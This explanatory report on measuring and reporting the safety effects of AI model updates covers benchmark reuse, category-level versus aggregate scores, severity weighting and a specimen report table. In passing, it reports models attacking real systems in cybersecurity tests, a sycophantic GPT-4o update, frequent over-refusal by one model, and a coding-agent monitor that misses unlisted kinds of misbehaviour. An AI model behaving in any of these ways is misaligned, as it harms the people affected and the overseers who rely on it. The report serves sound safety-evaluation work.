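A frozen test set makes versions comparable, but developers who use it repeatedly will start to choose versions that suit its particular prompts. Chance alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose 20 versions all have a true score of 90% and their errors are independent. On 200 prompts, the highest score will be about 94% on average, so a developer who picks that version will record a false gain of about 4 points.

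A second set of prompts, which nobody uses until the developer has chosen a version, removes this bias. The developer should run both the old and new models on it, so that a lower score on a harder set isn't mistaken for a regression. The second set should also contain different kinds of prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering in the study by Tang and colleagues almost eliminated successful attacks on HarmBench, but the model still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. They had not tuned the steering on HarmBench, so the gap doesn't prove overfitting, but it does show that a model can get a near-perfect result on one safety test and still fail many of the prompts in another.

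Test sets also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced harder prompts for disallowed content after its models nearly reached the top score on the earlier ones, and later replaced its jailbreak test with longer, adaptive conversations. After each replacement, new results can't be compared with older ones unless the developer also runs the older models on the new test.

### Categories nobody listed

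An audit can protect only the categories on its list. To test how well its monitor for coding agents would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed a known category from the monitor's instructions and reran it on labelled cases. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at severity level 3 as level 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half as level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated level 3 or 4, so they would probably miss many serious failures of an unlisted kind. The company is developing further checks that pass unusual cases from the lower levels to reviewers.

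Open-ended review, in which people or other models look for problems without a fixed list, can find some of these failures but miss others. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But after Anthropic's models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It searched the training of Claude Mythos 5 for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules.

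Staged release, which gives a new version to a small share of users first, can reveal problems the tests missed. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a first stage of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but someone still has to recognise it. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has promised gradual rollouts, a waiting period and broader tests.

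A developer can also use a staged release to separate the effects of fixes that have all passed the earlier tests. If the developer randomly decides whether each user gets A, and separately whether each user gets B, the users fall into four groups with neither fix, only A, only B or both. Comparing these groups repeats the full factorial test on real conversations, and it avoids the confusion that arose when Anthropic's three changes reached different users at different times.

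## Should safety be reported by category or as one score?

A developer who has audited a bundle of safety fixes has a score for every category in every configuration, and must decide how much of this to publish. Disaggregated reporting means publishing each category's result, sample size and uncertainty along with the aggregate score.

The practice of reporting results separately began with groups of people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, giving its results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. System cards apply much the same idea to categories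 of harm.

The main argument for reporting the effects of safety fixes by category is that one fix can raise some scores and lower others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that in recent studies, training aimed at one dimension of responsible AI consistently made others worse. The experiments above don't support so strong a rule, since a few methods improved every category tested. But readers can't identify those methods from a total, because they can't recover the category scores from it. If they have the category scores, they can still compute a total with whatever weights they prefer.

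### Categories within categories

*Beyond Binary Labels*, by Li and colleagues, introduces DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English, sorted into 11 categories, 34 subcategories and 84 labels. Each prompt has its own checklist of possible harms, with exceptions such as an explicit refusal or common legal knowledge. An answer counts as unsafe if it matches any harm on the list and no exception applies. A judge model using these checklists agreed with human raters on 95% of 236 answers, compared with 87% when it had only a general instruction.

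The three models described earlier, with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, also differed on intellectual property, where MiniMax-M3 did worst at 27.3%. Their rates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons ranged from 13.7% to 18.8%, but on radiological and nuclear weapons alone they ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Reporting only the 11 category scores would have hidden most of that difference. It is the largest gap in any subcategory, though, so chance has probably exaggerated it.

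A model can also have a low unsafe rate because it is unhelpful. Li and colleagues score usefulness separately, from 0 to 3. GPT-OSS-120B had low unsafe rates in every category, but most of its usefulness scores were below 1.5, partly because it often refused outright. Llama-3.1-8B was about as unhelpful, with an average usefulness score of 1.43, but its unsafe rate averaged 41%. A table of unsafe rates alone would make GPT-OSS-120B look like a clear success.

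### The case for a single score

Ghosh and colleagues gave AILuminate a top-level grade because people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release, buy or permit a system. Twelve separate hazard grades aren't enough by themselves to settle such a decision.

A single score also makes systems easy to compare, but only if companies ran the same tests, and the same is true of category scores. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluations of the leading models used only 12. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) found no single protocol that covered several dimensions of safety and that evaluators had applied consistently across leading models.

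Readers can also use a single score to make comparisons it doesn't support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies, and the summer edition gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these scores combine technical risk assessment with governance, transparency and preparation for severe failures, which makes them more useful for judging vendors than for ranking products. They would therefore be of little help to someone choosing a chatbot for a crisis service.

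Procurement is a harder case because a buyer has to pick one system. Gautam and colleagues studied such a choice for a Norwegian public agency. They tested two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios, running each model ten times. Borealis had the higher average at every size, by between 0.8 and 14.2 points, although the smallest gap was within the noise. But in the scenarios about language, the two families scored about the same, and Borealis had slightly more critical failures at three of the four sizes. The average also didn't show whether any model was good enough. The largest Borealis model did best, but it scored only 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3% of cases. Gautam and colleagues recommend giving the buyer all the results instead of a ranking.

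Pooling has the advantage of reducing noise, as the sample-size calculations above showed. But it makes the estimate of the average more precise, not the estimate for self-harm or any other category. It also doesn't remove every kind of error. Ghosh and colleagues considered mistakes by the evaluator models the largest source of error in AILuminate, large enough for a system's error band to span more than one grade. If an evaluator consistently flags too many safe answers, adding prompts won't correct that bias.

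A clear decision rule doesn't require a single score. "Release if no category falls by more than its margin" gives a yes or no, just as "release if the mean rises" does. Setting the margins takes more work in advance, but a rule based on the mean has the same judgements about acceptable losses hidden in its weights.

The best argument for a single score is probably that it limits selective reporting. If a model hasn't changed at all, about four of 84 labels will show a significant change at the 5% level, and roughly two of those will be gains that a company could advertise. A single score chosen before the test prevents the company from choosing which result to report afterward. This is a good reason to publish a single score alongside the category scores, but not to replace them with it.

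### Five summaries of the same results

The next table adds a fifth category, help with mass-casualty weapons, to the invented bundle from earlier. The old model failed on 5 of 1,000 prompts in that category and the new one fails on 20. The severity weights are also invented.

| Category | Old score | New score | Change | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 70 | 90 | +20 | 2 |
| Privacy | 75 | 79 | +4 | 1 |
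| Self-harm | 90 | 76 | −14 | 3 |
| Fraud | 65 | 77 | +12 | 1 |
| Mass-casualty weapons | 99.5 | 98 | −1.5 | 5 |

Here are five ways to summarise it.

| Summary | Old | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 79.9 | 84.0 | Better by 4.1 |
| Severity-weighted mean | 87.3 | 87.8 | Better by 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 78.9 | 83.6 | Better by 4.7 |
| Worst category | 65 | 76 | Better by 11 |
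| Categories that fell by more than 5 points | | | One |

Only the count of regressions reveals the loss on self-harm, and none of the five reveals that weapons failures have quadrupled.

**Severity weights.** With a weight of w on weapons and the other weights as in the table, the weighted sum of the changes is

2 × 20 + 4 − 3 × 14 + 12 − 1.5w = 14 − 1.5w.

The total falls only if w is above 9.3. A developer might reasonably think that one weapons failure is a thousand times as bad as one fraud failure. With w = 1,000, the total falls by about 1.5 points, but it is almost identical to the weapons score, and the 14-point loss on self-harm changes it by 0.04 points. A weight large enough for the total to reflect a severe but rare harm therefore hides nearly all changes in the other categories.

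In principle, the weights should come from expected harm,

H = f₁u₁h₁ + f₂u₂h₂ + … + fₖuₖhₖ,

where fᵢ is how often users make requests in category i, uᵢ is the share the model answers unsafely and hᵢ is the harm done by one unsafe answer. A safety benchmark measures only uᵢ. For weapons, any value of hᵢ would be close to a guess.

The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product. People use it to penalise uneven results, because a low score in one category lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. But it depends on ratios, so losing a point in a strong category lowers the mean less than losing a point in a weak one. Here fraud rises from 65 to 77 and self-harm falls from 90 to 76. Both scores change by a factor of 1.18, so the 12-point gain cancels the 14-point loss.

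The result also depends on whether the developer counts successes or failures. The old failure rates are 30, 25, 10, 35 and 0.5 per cent, with a geometric mean of 10.6. The new ones are 10, 21, 24, 23 and 2, with a geometric mean of 11.8. The bundle now looks worse on the same answers, because a fourfold rise in weapons failures counts as much as a fourfold rise in any other category. With the arithmetic mean, the comparison comes out the same whether the developer counts successes or failures, but the geometric mean of failure rates better reflects the rise in the rare harm. If any category has no failures, however, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other rates are.

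If the reported result is the score of the worst category, the weapons score in the example could fall from 98 to 77, or 23 failures in every 100 prompts, without affecting it.

Counting regressions gives a 6-point loss and a 60-point loss the same importance, and a 5-point margin is far too wide for weapons. A limit on the ratio of failures would work better for categories with few failures. If the developer allows failures to rise by at most half, both self-harm (2.4 times as many failures) and weapons (4 times as many) exceed the limit. With only 200 prompts, though, the weapons comparison would be about 1 failure against 4.

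Severity also varies within a category. Gautam and colleagues grade each conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4, and rescale the mean to a score out of 100. One model might get a 3 every time, while another gets a 4 in three quarters of the conversations and a 0 in the rest. Both would score 75. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of critical failures separately, which would be 0% for the first model and 25% for the second.

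### Normalisation and double counting

Published composite scores add further steps between the answers and the grade. AILuminate divides a system's percentage of unsafe answers by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers, regardless of the reference system's percentage. The reference is based on the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two scores for each hazard.

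Such normalisation lets a buyer compare a system with what is readily available, and it partly cancels the evaluators' tendency to flag safe answers. But "Good" can mean 1.4% unsafe answers on a hazard where the reference has 1%, and 14% where it has 10%. An update can move a system from 0.6 to 1.4 times the reference's rate, more than doubling its unsafe answers, without changing its grade. The reference will also probably improve over time, so an unchanged system's grade could fall.

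The overall grade can also differ sharply from the grade for a single hazard. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers 2% of the time on every hazard, and a system does so 0.2% of the time on eleven hazards and 8% on the twelfth. The system's overall rate is 0.85%, which is 0.43 times the reference rate and earns a "Very Good". On the twelfth hazard, its rate is 4 times the reference rate, which earns a "Poor". AILuminate publishes both grades, but a buyer who read only the overall grade would miss the problem.

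Double counting is easier to see in a composite of how chatbots affect people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on 809 behaviours, which they call metrics, in simulated conversations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, one metric can belong to more than one of the 14 subareas. This makes sense for a reader who looks up one subarea, but it would distort an average of subareas by counting shared metrics more than once. If two subareas have ten equally weighted metrics each and share one, failing the shared metric lowers both scores, and so their average, by 10 points, while failing any other metric lowers the average by 5.

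Categories with different names can also test the same thing, which makes the overlap less obvious. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is a method for auditing benchmarks one question at a time to find which capabilities they measure.

ImpactBench also shows that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Its models differed by 38.6 points in how reliably they avoided harmful behaviour but by only 15.9 points in how reliably they showed helpful behaviour. In a plain average of the two, avoiding harm could therefore move a model's total by about 2.4 times as much. Rescaling both measures to the same range first would also be defensible, but it would remove that difference and could change the ranking. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish the two rates separately and found that rankings shifted with the weighting, so MIT Media Lab declines to impose one weighting or name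 a best model. Yet the sample "nutrition labels" on the home page of MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* have an overall letter grade at the top, which requires a weighting.

### Who draws the categories, and how finely?

The people who choose the categories also decide what a benchmark leaves out. AILuminate's working group was open to anyone, but most members were researchers and engineers. They agreed on the hazards by consensus, without a public comment period, and wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English, following US cultural norms. Version 1.0 doesn't cover bias. To avoid inheriting one company's blind spots, Li and colleagues started from 204 provisions in public documents from the EU, the United States, China and elsewhere. However, a language model merged these into labels before safety specialists revised them. The Future of Life Institute says it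 aims to reduce large-scale risks, so its index includes preparation for severe failures, but a consumer organisation might choose different categories.

Letting more people, such as clinicians, teachers and people with lived experience, propose metrics for ImpactBench helps with coverage but doesn't produce agreement. When outside experts rated whether the models had shown particular behaviours, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Publishing the definitions and weights at least lets others see and change them.

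Finer categories reveal more but leave fewer prompts in each. DiagSafe averages about 42 prompts per label, so one answer moves a label's score by 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 points for a hazard in AILuminate. It makes sense to split a category if someone would act differently on the two parts because they differ in severity, in whom they affect or in how to repair them, as nuclear weapons and conventional explosives do. The developer should choose the categories before seeing the results and write enough prompts for each.

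The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge model rate health and financial advice from three leading models on a scale from 1 to 7. When the judge had no information about the user, it gave the advice about 5, or "safe". When it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and little support, it gave the same advice about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding personal details to the prompts, so that the models could adapt their answers, didn't close the gap. The study had no large-scale human ratings to check the judge against, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

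An average over all users can hide a loss for one age group. On ImpactBench, overall differences between teenage and adult users were modest, but the models were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try independently and 20 points less likely to give them emotional support without encouraging dependence. For most models on DiagSafe, unsafe rates were slightly higher in Chinese than in English and rose as conversations went on.

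Reporting every combination is impractical, since twelve hazards, three languages and two age groups already make 72. A developer can instead publish results for each hazard, each language and each age group, and add the few combinations where a failure would matter most, such as self-harm among teenagers.

### What current benchmarks and rules require

MLCommons publishes overall and hazard grades for the systems it has tested in English and French. A developer may advertise a result only for a system with the same parameters, system prompt and safety features as the tested one. If the developer adds a new system prompt, it has to present the system as untested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. Results from retired versions of the benchmark must carry a warning that they are obsolete. These policies forbid a developer from carrying an old grade over to a new bundle, but they don't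 require it to show which hazards got better or worse.

A grade also applies only to the kind of prompt used in the test. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on ordinary AILuminate prompts, but Stanford HAI reports that safety fell in every model tested with jailbreaks. MLCommons has a draft jailbreak benchmark that keeps the same hazards and measures how much less safe models become under attack.

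Official documents are less specific about how to report results. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework mentions breaking accuracy results down by segments of the data as an option. The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to describe its performance for specific groups where appropriate. It also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists four risks that developers must assess, which don't include self-harm or privacy: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these documents requires a table comparing every category before and after an update.

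### A specimen report

The table below is one possible format, filled in for the invented bundle of fixes A and B. P is the product's system prompt. The old version has neither fix, and has P wherever the new version does. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts in each category, and the same judge scores them. With b negative flips and c positive flips among n prompts, the 95% interval for the difference is

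(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

For self-harm with P, b is 165 and c is 25, which gives −14 ± 2.6 points.

| Category | Active in new version | Prompts | Old score | New score | Difference (95% interval) | Flips: negative / positive | Severe failures: old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | A, B, P | 1,000 | 70 | 90 | +20 (17.1 to 22.9) | 30 / 230 | 42 → 15 |
| Privacy | A, B, P | 1,000 | 75 | 79 | +4 (1.4 to 6.6) | 70 / 110 | 10 → 24 |
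| Privacy, B off | A, P | 1,000 | 75 | 67 | −8 (−10.4 to −5.6) | 120 / 40 | 10 → 37 |
| Self-harm | A, B, P | 1,000 | 90 | 76 | −14 (−16.6 to −11.4) | 165 / 25 | 20 → 61 |
| Self-harm, no system prompt | A, B | 1,000 | 82 | 61 | −21 (−24.1 to −17.9) | 250 / 40 | 45 → 118 |
| Fraud | A, B, P | 1,000 | 65 | 77 | +12 (9.1 to 14.9) | 60 / 180 | 9 → 7 |
| Mass-casualty weapons | A, B, P | 1,000 | 99.5 | 98 | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.7) | 17 / 2 | 2 → 9 |
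| Mean of the five, equal weights | A, B, P | 5,000 | 79.9 | 84.0 | +4.1 (3.0 to 5.2) | 342 / 547 | 83 → 116 |

The mean score rises by 4.1 points, but severe failures increase from 83 to 116. Privacy improves on average, but its severe failures more than double, and the row without B shows that privacy depends on B. A company that sells the model without the system prompt can see that its customers will get a self-harm score of 61 instead of 76.

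The table needs a short note, based on the list Gautam and colleagues recommend, explaining how the developer obtained the numbers. The note should give the versions of the prompts, scoring guide and judge, the sampling settings, and the number of reruns. It should also state what the results don't establish, such as legal compliance or safety in untested categories.
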